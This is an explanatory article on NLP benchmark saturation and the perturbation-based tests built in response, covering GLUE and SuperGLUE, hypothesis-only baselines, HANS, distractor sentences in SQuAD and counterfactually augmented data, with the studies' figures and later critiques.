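# Counterfactual rewriting, contrast sets, behavioural checklists and adversarial GLUE as responses to benchmark saturation

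## Why high benchmark scores stopped being informative

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare AI models. Benchmark saturation occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum, and to each other, that the benchmark no longer separates them. Between 2018 and 2021, language models matched or passed human scores on several standard tests of English, yet the same models often failed when someone changed a few words of a question. Researchers responded by building tests from such changes: rewritten examples, small groups of edits to a single test item, checklists of simple behaviours, and questions chosen or altered to make an existing model fail.

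Benchmarks of those years usually had two parts. Teams trained a model on the larger part, the training set, and scored it on the test set, whose answers the model had not seen. From 2018 most teams began with a model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further on the task's own examples. Dataset makers normally drew the training and test sets from a single collection. A test set made this way is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Its questions share whatever quirks the training questions have, which causes most of the trouble with high scores.

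### GLUE and SuperGLUE

The best known of these benchmarks was GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, gathered nine existing English tasks behind one website. A team uploaded its model's answers and got back a score for each task and an overall average, with every task counting equally. Later researchers perturbed five of the nine over and over:

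- SST-2 gives a sentence from a film review and asks whether it is positive or negative.
- QQP gives two questions from the website Quora and asks whether they mean the same thing.
- MNLI (also written MultiNLI) gives two sentences and asks whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open.
- QNLI gives a question and a sentence from Wikipedia and asks whether the sentence contains the answer.
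- RTE asks a two-way version of the MNLI question, entailment or no entailment, about news and Wikipedia text. It has about 2,500 training pairs where MNLI has 393,000.

Scores on GLUE rose quickly. A system built on ELMo, an early method for representing words in context, scored 66.5, OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8, and BERT scored 80.2. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how much room was left by paying crowdworkers to take the test, and arrived at a human score of 87.1. The best model had 83.9 on 24 May 2019. Microsoft's MT-DNN passed the human score on 6 June with 87.6, and by early July the record was 88.4.

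Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, with good reason. Their workers were non-experts who practised on 20 examples per task, and the human answer was the majority vote of five of them. On QQP, these workers got 80.4% right against BERT's 89.3%. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs from the same source, while Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels. When they fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 pairs, it scored 77.8%, below the humans. Some of BERT's lead on QQP therefore probably came from familiarity with that dataset's labelling conventions.

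MT-DNN's lead over the human score on GLUE also depended heavily on a single task, WNLI, in which a system must work out what a pronoun refers to. For a year, no system had beaten the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer. Microsoft then built a method specifically for WNLI and scored 89.0%. That gain added about 2.7 points to the nine-task average, several times the half-point by which MT-DNN beat the human score.

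GLUE also included a small diagnostic set of hand-written sentence pairs covering phenomena such as negation and quantifiers. Humans scored 0.80 on this set, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.42 when their average on the main benchmark had already passed the human score, and on some kinds of sentence they did no better than chance. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded that GLUE no longer measured progress well and offered a replacement with eight harder tasks, two of them carried over from GLUE. Their best baseline scored 71.5 and humans scored 89.8, and they expected the gaps to be challenging to close.

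Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human average of 89.8 on the SuperGLUE benchmark about twenty months after the benchmark's release. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports a score of 89.9 on 29 December 2020 and 90.3 for a combination of several models on 6 January 2021. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that beating the human average is different from beating humans on every task. People still scored higher than DeBERTa on working out what pronouns refer to (100 to 95.9) and telling apart the senses of a word (80.0 to 77.5), while much of the model's average came from a reading task on which the human score was only 81.8. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later argued that these human baselines were too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance.

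### Natural language inference without the premise

MNLI and RTE are both cases of natural language inference (NLI), the task of saying whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. The instructions for SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs from 2015, used this illustration. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses go with it:

- "There are animals outdoors." (entailment)
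- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." (neutral: possible, but the premise leaves it open)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." (contradiction)

Crowdworkers got a premise from a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. This is a cheap way to collect half a million examples, but it encourages habits of wording, since someone who has to invent a contradiction every minute or so will soon rely on the word "not".

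Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well those habits predicted the labels. They trained a simple text classifier, which used only words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which gets 34.3% on SNLI. The classifier got 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets, where the most common label gets about 35%. They call these clues annotation artifacts, meaning patterns that result from how a dataset was written and predict the label without the skill being tested. "Nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, and so was "cat", presumably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, because workers added a purpose or a cause. "Animal" and "outdoors"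 were associated with entailment, and both appear in the example from the instructions.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did much the same with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI. They also tested nine other NLI datasets. On six of the ten, the hypothesis-only model beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label. Crowdworkers' habits can't fully explain this, because one of the six was converted automatically from older linguistic data. On that dataset, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6%, above the best published result for any system, including those that used the premise.

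These results show that full models could score well while ignoring the premise, but not that they do ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into an Easy part, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part, for 86.5% overall. Hard examples may be difficult for other reasons too, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. The Hard score is also well above chance, which means the model was using some information from the premise.

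The same weakness appears in much newer tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions about images, without receiving the image or the question. Random guessing would give 10%. The paper adds that a model does not necessarily use such a shortcut when it is given the question.

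### Word overlap and distractor sentences

A model can use both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models were mostly checking whether the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. In MNLI that rule works. The authors counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. So they built a test set, HANS, in which it fails half the time, and gave it three versions of the rule to catch:

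| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Every hypothesis word occurs in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

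A program generated 30,000 such pairs from templates, half of them true entailments. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the HANS pairs where the rule gives the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where the rule gives the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions of the rule, while random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators").

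HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowdworkers got 76% on HANS and 92% on MNLI, though three linguists got 97% on HANS. The pattern of errors is better evidence than overall accuracy, because crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), while BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, but little in MNLI had required it to. The improvement did not extend to every kind of sentence, however. In one run, they held back all the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis but kept the passives that don't. BERT then got every held-back sentence wrong, probably because it had learned a new rule that a passive premise means no entailment.

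A similar result had appeared in reading comprehension two years earlier. SQuAD is a dataset of about 108,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph, and the F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question, invented a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the wording. For example, one paragraph on the Super Bowl names John Elway as the quarterback who played at 38. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a Jeff Dean and a "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading model changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

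Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst-case result because the procedure tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. With one sentence chosen at random, the models' average still fell to about 47, while human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

When a changed input like this one alters the model's answer but not the correct answer, it is called an adversarial example. In the better-known adversarial images, invisible noise changes how a model classifies a picture, because the model is too sensitive to changes that don't matter. Jia and Liang pointed out that the reading models had the opposite fault. They called these models "overly stable" because they accepted a sentence about a different man in a different game as an answer to the question. A test for one of these faults will not necessarily find the other.

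### Three causes of a ceiling score

A score near the ceiling has at least three possible causes, which can occur together. The model may have learned the skill. It may have learned a shortcut that relies on a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the label in the data but could be changed without changing the correct label. Or test items may have leaked into its training data, in which case it may have memorised the answers.

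A high score may mean that models have solved the task. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a numerical index to judge nearly half of 60 current benchmarks saturated. They noted that if a saturated benchmark was valid, its task can count as solved. Researchers should also check for leakage before blaming it for high scores. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on several older NLI benchmarks, including HANS and MNLI, and found almost no effect of contamination.

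If we change the premise in the two-dogs example so that the dogs are asleep in a kitchen, but keep the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", the right answer becomes contradiction. A model with the skill will change its answer. A model that relies on the hypothesis alone cannot, because the hypothesis is the same, and a model that has memorised the original pair will probably repeat the stored label. The edit therefore distinguishes the skill from a shortcut or a leak, but it does not distinguish between the last two, since both lead to the same wrong answer. Separating them requires fresh, unedited questions from the same source, on which a shortcut will still work but a memorised answer will not help.

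Edits that leave the correct answer unchanged are weaker evidence about leakage than edits that change it, because a model that had memorised "John Elway" could give that answer despite the extra sentence and look robust. GLUE accidentally contained an example of the stronger kind. In WNLI, sentences from the training set reappear in the development set (a practice test set with public answers) with the opposite label, so a model that memorises its training data can score far below chance.

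A drop in score can also be misleading. The edited questions may be harder, or the editors may have mislabelled some of them, which is why human scores on the edited set are important. A score that doesn't drop can mislead too if the model has trained on that type of edit, as BERT had after its extra HANS examples.

The methods that researchers have built on this idea differ in who makes the change and in what they use it for.

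| Method | Who makes the change | Does the correct answer change? | Is a model used in the making? | Training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual rewriting | Crowdworkers | Yes | No | Both |
| Contrast sets | Experts, often the dataset's authors | Mostly | No | Testing |
| Behavioural checklists | Testers, with templates and small programs | Depends on the test | Sometimes, to suggest words | Testing |
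| Adversarial filtering and writing | A program removes easy items, or people write hard ones | No fixed rule; often there is no original to edit | Yes | Both |
| Adversarial GLUE | Attack programs and people, with human checks | No | Yes | Testing |
| Question families | People or programs | Often | Sometimes | Testing |

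## Rewriting examples by hand so that the label flips

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews and NLI pairs just enough to change the correct label. A training set with these rewrites added is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD). The rewrites can also serve as a test set.

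### Spurious associations as a causal idea

Training pushes a classifier towards any feature that helps predict the label, and in a set of film reviews the word "horror" helps predict a negative one. Kaushik and colleagues argued that explaining what is wrong with using it takes causality as well as statistics. They called an association spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a cause shared by the feature and the label, rather than from any effect of one on the other. The practical test is to imagine changing only the feature. A negative review of a dull horror film stays negative if someone edits it to describe a dull romance, but probably not if they change "dull" to "gripping".

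This account fits SNLI less well, because the label itself led workers to write "no", and deleting a "no" can change the correct label. The word is still a poor guide to the label because its effect depends on the premise, which a shortcut leaves out.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, conceded that the causal model behind the first study had been unclear, and described two ways to read it. In one, the text causes the label, as when an annotator judges a review. In the other, the label is the reviewer's opinion, which causes some of the words. An edited review is then what the same person would have written about the same film if they had held the opposite opinion. On both readings, the edit breaks the link between the label and background features such as genre.

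They also used a small linear model to show why a classifier would rely on a spurious feature when a better one is available. A hidden factor z influences two features, x₁ and x₂, but the label y depends only on x₁. With every coefficient and variance set to 1, and with u₁, u₂ and u₃ as independent noise, the model is:

x₁ = z + u₁  x₂ = z + u₂  y = x₁ + u₃

A regression of y on both features correctly gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. If x₁ is instead measured with extra noise of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because x₂ now carries some information about z that the noisy measurement of x₁ has lost. As the noise grows, the weight on x₁ falls towards 0 and the weight on x₂ rises towards 0.5. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argued that a neural network that represents opinion words imperfectly is in a similar position, though they called the analysis speculative.

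Researchers working on gender bias had already added altered copies of sentences to training data. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues called their method counterfactual data augmentation. A program swapped gendered words, so the training set contained both "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she". In one model that identified which words refer to the same person, this cut measured gender bias by 66% and left accuracy almost unchanged. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) describes a similar swap, and *It's All in the Name* (2019) extended the approach to first names.

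These swaps teach a model what to ignore, because they keep the label the same: "the doctor" still refers to the same person after the swap. Kaushik and colleagues wanted edits that change the label, so that a model would learn what to use. No word list could produce those edits reliably, so they hired people to make them by hand.

### How crowdworkers edited the reviews

The editors worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They had to live in the United States and have at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Each editor saw a text with a new label and had to revise the text to make the label accurate, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes.

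The reviews came from IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest fifth and drew 2,500 from the training half, with equal numbers of each label. Two workers rewrote each review. Over four weeks the researchers inspected every rewrite and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable rewrite. The researchers divided the remaining 2,440 into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing, each with one rewrite chosen at random. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) later made new edits to the same 488 test reviews.

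One positive review called the film *Election* "a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama". In the negative version the film is "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing", and "thriller-drama" has acquired scare quotes. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit, including these:

| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | is fantastic | is supposed to be fantastic |
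| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | a "deep" and "realistic" (who are they kidding?) view |
| Inserting a phrase | hardly any action | hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes) |
| Weakening with a qualifier | more and more intriguing | only slightly more intriguing |
| Changing the rating | 3 stars out of 10 | 8 stars out of 10 |

The two editors of a review usually changed different places. Kaushik and colleagues marked every position where an editor had replaced or inserted something, then divided the number of positions both editors had changed by the number at least one had changed. This overlap averaged 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and 16.2% for the longest. A long review expresses its opinion in many places, so editors can reverse it in many ways. The new labels can still be right, but one editor's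 changes don't reliably show which words made the review positive or negative.

### How crowdworkers edited the sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from SNLI. In one task, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels. In a second task, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise, again once for each label. Every original pair therefore had up to four rewrites. These are two of the originals, with some of their edits:

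| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | contradiction |
| Revised hypothesis | (same) | The man wears glasses. | entailment |
| Revised hypothesis | (same) | The man wears bifocals. | neutral |
| Original | An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. | There is an elderly woman in a crowd. | entailment |
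| Revised premise | An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. | (same) | neutral |

Three other workers then checked each pair. If they agreed, their verdict stood; otherwise, the researchers decided. The researchers kept an original only if all four of its rewrites were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The final set has 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing, half with revised premises and half with revised hypotheses.

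Some labels that passed are still debatable. In one original premise, a woman cuts something with scissors, which entails "A woman uses a tool". The editor changed the premise so that she is reading something about scissors, and the new label is "contradiction". But a woman who is reading could also be using a tool, so "neutral" seems at least as good.

Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification. In pilot studies, revising a review took about five minutes and revising a sentence about four, so the pay for revisions came to $7.80 to $9.75 an hour. The study cost $10,778.14, or roughly 94 cents for each revised example in the final datasets. Researchers now give much of this work to language models. *iFlip* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses open models to edit IMDb and SNLI texts so that their labels flip.

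### Accuracy on edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes use only which words occur and how often. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that processes words in order and is trained from scratch. The other two build on ELMo and BERT, which were already trained on English text. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 50.

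| Training reviews | Test reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | original | 80.0 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 87.4 |
| 1,707 original | edited | 51.0 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | original | 58.3 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 80.4 |
| 1,707 edited | edited | 91.2 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 82.0 | 90.8 |

The SVM's accuracy fell from 80% to 51% on the edited reviews, and the Bi-LSTM's fell from 79.3% to 55.7%. The edits did change some of the SVM's answers, because if it had given its old answer to every edited review, it would have been right only where it had been wrong before, about 20% of the time. But in many reviews, the words the editor left alone outweighed the changed ones.

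The drop is hard to attribute to harder reviews, because the lower half of the table shows that classifiers trained on edited reviews did well on edited reviews and badly on the originals. Each group had therefore learned something that did not carry over to the other kind of text. Kaushik and colleagues looked for these patterns directly by deleting the edited passages from the training reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either opinion, yet the SVM still classified 57.8% of the original test reviews correctly and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. BERT got 49.2%, no better than guessing.

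The edits affected BERT much less, lowering its accuracy only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Kaushik and colleagues suggested that pretraining had helped, because the quirks of IMDb may not have held in the other text BERT had seen. Results from larger pretrained models support this. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned several on the same 1,707 original reviews. RoBERTa-Large scored 93.4% on original reviews and 93.0% on edited ones, and XLNet-Large scored 95.3% and 93.9%. A larger version of BERT did slightly better on the edited reviews than on the originals. The large drops on sentiment therefore occurred mostly in models trained only on a couple of thousand film reviews, and they are weak evidence about the pretrained models that had reached the top of GLUE.

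### Accuracy on edited sentence pairs

Pretraining did not rescue BERT on NLI. This table gives its accuracy after fine-tuning on different sets, where always choosing the commonest label would score about 35%:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
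| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

BERT trained on 1,670 pairs scored 72.2% on the original examples and 39.7% on those with revised premises. Training on 500,000 pairs of the same kind raised these scores to 90.4% and 54.3%, but the gap between them widened slightly, from 32.5 to 36.1 percentage points.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained a Bi-LSTM on hypotheses alone. After 500,000 pairs it got 69% of the originals right, about what Poliak and colleagues had found. Because it never sees the premise, it gives the same answer when only the premise changes. If that answer was right for the original, it is wrong for both rewrites, and if it was wrong, it is right for one of the two. The model should therefore score 15.5% on the rewrites, half of the remaining 31%, and it scored 15.4%. By the same calculation, BERT trained on the same number of pairs would have scored about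 5% if it had ignored the premise. It scored 54.3%, so it was using the premise but still got nearly half the rewritten pairs wrong.

Revised hypotheses are a weaker test of this shortcut. The hypothesis-only model scored 53.2% on them, well above chance, so the editors evidently left some of the usual clues in their new sentences. Those clues probably explain part of BERT's higher scores in the last column.

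Shortcuts explain only part of the drop, however. When BERT trained on 3,300 pairs with revised premises, it scored only 66.3% on test pairs of the same kind, which is lower than its score on original pairs after training on half as many originals. The edited pairs seem to be somewhat harder or to have noisier labels. But this leaves a large part of the gap unexplained, since BERT reached 64.6% on revised premises after training on 6,664 edited pairs together with their originals, ten points above the model trained on 500,000 originals.

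### Training on originals and edits together

The combined NLI data is designed to make the hypothesis-only shortcut nearly useless. Each original pair appears with its four rewrites. Three of these five pairs share a hypothesis, each with a different label, so a model that looks only at the hypothesis gets contradictory feedback. When Kaushik and colleagues retrained the hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM on this mixture, its accuracy on original pairs fell from 69% to 44%. Part of that fall is due to the smaller training set. The same model got 60.2% when trained on 8,300 original pairs, which is the fairer baseline. Always choosing the most common label gets 34.7%, and the model fell to that level only when the researchers also left the original pairs out of training.

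In reviews, flipping the label balances how often words unrelated to the opinion appear with each label. Suppose "horror" appears in 30 negative training reviews and 10 positive ones. Editors reverse the opinion in each but have no reason to change the genre, so the rewrites add 30 positive reviews and 10 negative ones that contain the word. "Horror" then appears in 40 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts the label. The SVM trained on the original reviews gave high weight to "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative review, and to "romantic", "will" and "my" as signs of a positive one. After training on both versions, these words lost their influence.

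Training on originals and rewrites together did little harm to accuracy on ordinary reviews. BERT trained on 1,707 original reviews and their rewrites scored 88.5% on the original test reviews and 95.1% on the edited ones. Trained on the same total number of reviews, all originals, it scored 90.2% and 86.1%. Its 1.7-point loss on original reviews was the largest among the five classifiers, three of which improved. The loss was larger in NLI, where BERT's accuracy on the original pairs fell by 4.3 points.

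The high scores on edited reviews may partly reflect editors' habits that the models learned in training. To check for such habits, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited texts from originals. BERT got 77.3% of reviews right, where guessing would get 50%. A model that can recognise an edited review could in principle learn one set of clues for edited reviews and another for originals. Yang and colleagues pointed out that the same group of workers wrote the training and test rewrites, which may favour models trained on those rewrites. The simple word-counting SVM scored 91.2% on edited reviews, higher than any classifier in the first table scored on originals with the same amount of data, which also suggests that the rewrites have a fairly uniform style.

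On SNLI, BERT could barely tell revised text from original text. It got 69.7% on revised hypotheses and 64.8% on revised premises, while always answering "revised" gets 66.7%. Even so, Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the edited pairs strengthened existing associations between negation words and contradiction, and between word overlap and entailment.

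### Reviews from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp

A better check is text that neither IMDb's reviewers nor the editors wrote. Kaushik and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, without any further training. Each cell gives accuracy after training on about 3,400 original reviews, then after training on the same number made up of originals and rewrites:

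| Test data | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 → 77.1 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 → 66.5 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 → 87.6 | 77.5 → 89.6 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The rewrites helped in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon reviews, which lost 0.7 points, and ELMo gained only half a point on Twitter. The Bi-LSTM and naive Bayes improved most, by between 8 and 17 points, while BERT gained about 4 or 5. These gains are the study's best evidence that the classifiers had learned something about opinion in general, because recognising the editors' style would not help them classify product reviews.

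The comparison uses equal numbers of reviews, but the rewrites cost more. IMDb already had tens of thousands of labelled reviews that could be added for free, while each rewrite took a worker about five minutes. The rewrites were worth the money on the edited test reviews, where BERT scored 95.1% after training on 3,400 reviews, a mix of originals and rewrites, and only 88.3% after training on 19,000 originals. The study did not test models trained on the larger set of originals on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp. It also did not test its NLI models on pairs from another source, where Joshi and He reported that later results were mixed.

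## Whether training on counterfactual rewrites makes models more robust

In the first experiments with counterfactually augmented data (CAD), classifiers trained on film reviews and their rewrites became more accurate on product reviews and tweets. Later studies of other tasks found smaller benefits or none. The results differ partly because the studies used different comparisons. Rewrites usually help when researchers add them to a small training set. It is harder to show that they help more than the same number of ordinary examples, or than the number that the same money would buy.

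### Adding noise to the words that editors changed

In their second study, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether editors had found the words that really determine the label. If they had, destroying those words in the training data should do most harm on text from other sources, because the classifier would have to rely on genre and other background clues that don't carry over. The researchers replaced words in the IMDb training reviews with random ones. In one condition they replaced only the words that editors had changed, and in the other only the rest. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once they had replaced every word of that kind:

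| Classifier | Words replaced in training | IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | those the editors changed | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | all the others | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | those the editors changed | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | all the others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

On IMDb, damaging the background words hurt performance about as much as damaging the edited words, so the background words were helping. On Yelp, the edited words mattered much more. The SVM did slightly better without the background words, but BERT lost 13.6 points, which suggests that the editors had left some useful words unchanged. This pattern did not appear when Kaushik and colleagues used automatic methods to choose the important words.

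They ran a similar test on NLI, using SNLI pairs in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified the label. Noise in the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels used. Noise in the other words lowered it only to 70.8%. But they had kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these had far more highlighted words than unhighlighted ones, so noise in the highlighted words destroyed more of the text.

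These experiments suggest that people can pick out words whose meaning carries over to new kinds of text, but they do not show whether rewriting is a good way to use that knowledge. The same study tested this more directly for sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues repeated their earlier comparison on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data with four classifiers, this time with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. They also tried four style-transfer programs, which automatically turn positive text into negative text and the reverse. Training on the human rewrites gave better results than training on ordinary reviews in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. Most of the automatic rewrites gave worse results than ordinary reviews.

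### Competency problems and single-word clues

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave a more general reason to edit data. They argued that in a language-understanding task, no single word should reveal the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic one, and judges from the context. They define a competency problem as a task in which every feature is uninformative on its own. With two labels, and with xᵢ standing for the presence of a particular word, this means:

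p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

By this definition, the link between "amazing" and praise is as spurious as the link between "horror" and complaint. This is stricter than the causal account, which treats "amazing" as a legitimate reason for a positive label. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but their objection applies when the aim is to build or test a system that understands how language expresses an opinion.

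They also modelled how bias gets into a dataset. Suppose a person draws examples from an unbiased source, but discards an example with probability r whenever it contains a certain word and has label 0. Among the examples with that word, everything with label 1 survives, along with a share 1 − r of those with label 0. The word then appears with label 1 in this proportion of cases:

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

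If r is 0.2, the proportion is 55.6%. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct this bias, but makes it easier to detect. The usual test statistic is z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n), where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of times the word occurs. At 55.6%, z rises from 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, to 11.1 after 10,000, which could not. A large dataset can therefore contain many weak but reliable clues.

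Gardner and colleagues found this in SNLI, where a three-label version of the test picked out "nobody" and also everyday words such as "for" and "to", associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", associated with entailment. They then gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The words with the strongest associations raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the words with the weakest. One-word inputs are unnatural, however, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

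Editing can weaken such clues, depending on how often the label changes. Gardner and colleagues call this frequency the edit sensitivity. They proved, under strong assumptions, that edits of a biased dataset are free of single-word clues only if the label changes half the time, or if editors flip every feature, which is impossible in practice. CAD always changes the label, so it seems to break this rule. But the proof concerns the edited examples by themselves, and CAD combines them with the originals. The difference shows in the earlier example of 40 reviews containing the word "horror":

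| Reviews containing "horror" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 30 | 10 |
| Edits, if every label changes | 10 | 30 |
| Edits, if half of each group's labels change | 20 | 20 |
| Originals plus edits, if every label changes | 40 | 40 |
| Originals plus edits, if half of each group's labels change | 50 | 30 |

Changing every label balances the combined training set but leaves the edits with the opposite bias. This fits the poor scores of classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues trained on edited reviews alone. Changing half the labels suits a set used by itself, such as a test set. Gardner and colleagues checked two expert-written test sets. In the edited questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an edit sensitivity of 0.43, and almost no word predicted the answer. In the edited IMDb reviews, the median was 1.0, and individual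 words seemed to predict the label about as strongly as in the original reviews.

The proof assumes that an editor's choice of which words to change is unrelated to whether the label changes, but real editors choose words in order to change the label. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline and recommend that dataset builders measure the clues as they collect edits.

### The same number of ordinary examples

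The main evidence against CAD comes from NLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on three sets:

| Training set | Pairs | Different words | Different four-word sequences |
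|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 |
| The same originals plus human rewrites | 8,300 | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 8,300 | 6,200 | 60,200 |

They trained RoBERTa 20 times in each condition with varying settings, used five samples of ordinary pairs, and tested the models on the 20,000 MNLI validation pairs. SNLI's premises are all photo captions, while MNLI's come from ten kinds of text, so this tests generalization. Adding the rewrites to the 1,700 originals improved the median score, but training on 8,300 ordinary pairs did just as well. One reason may be that a minimal edit repeats most of its original, so the set with rewrites contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

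On most sets of specially designed test sentences, the two larger training sets again gave similar scores. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the correct answer. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on originals and rewrites than after training on the originals alone, so the extra 6,600 pairs had made it less robust to negation.

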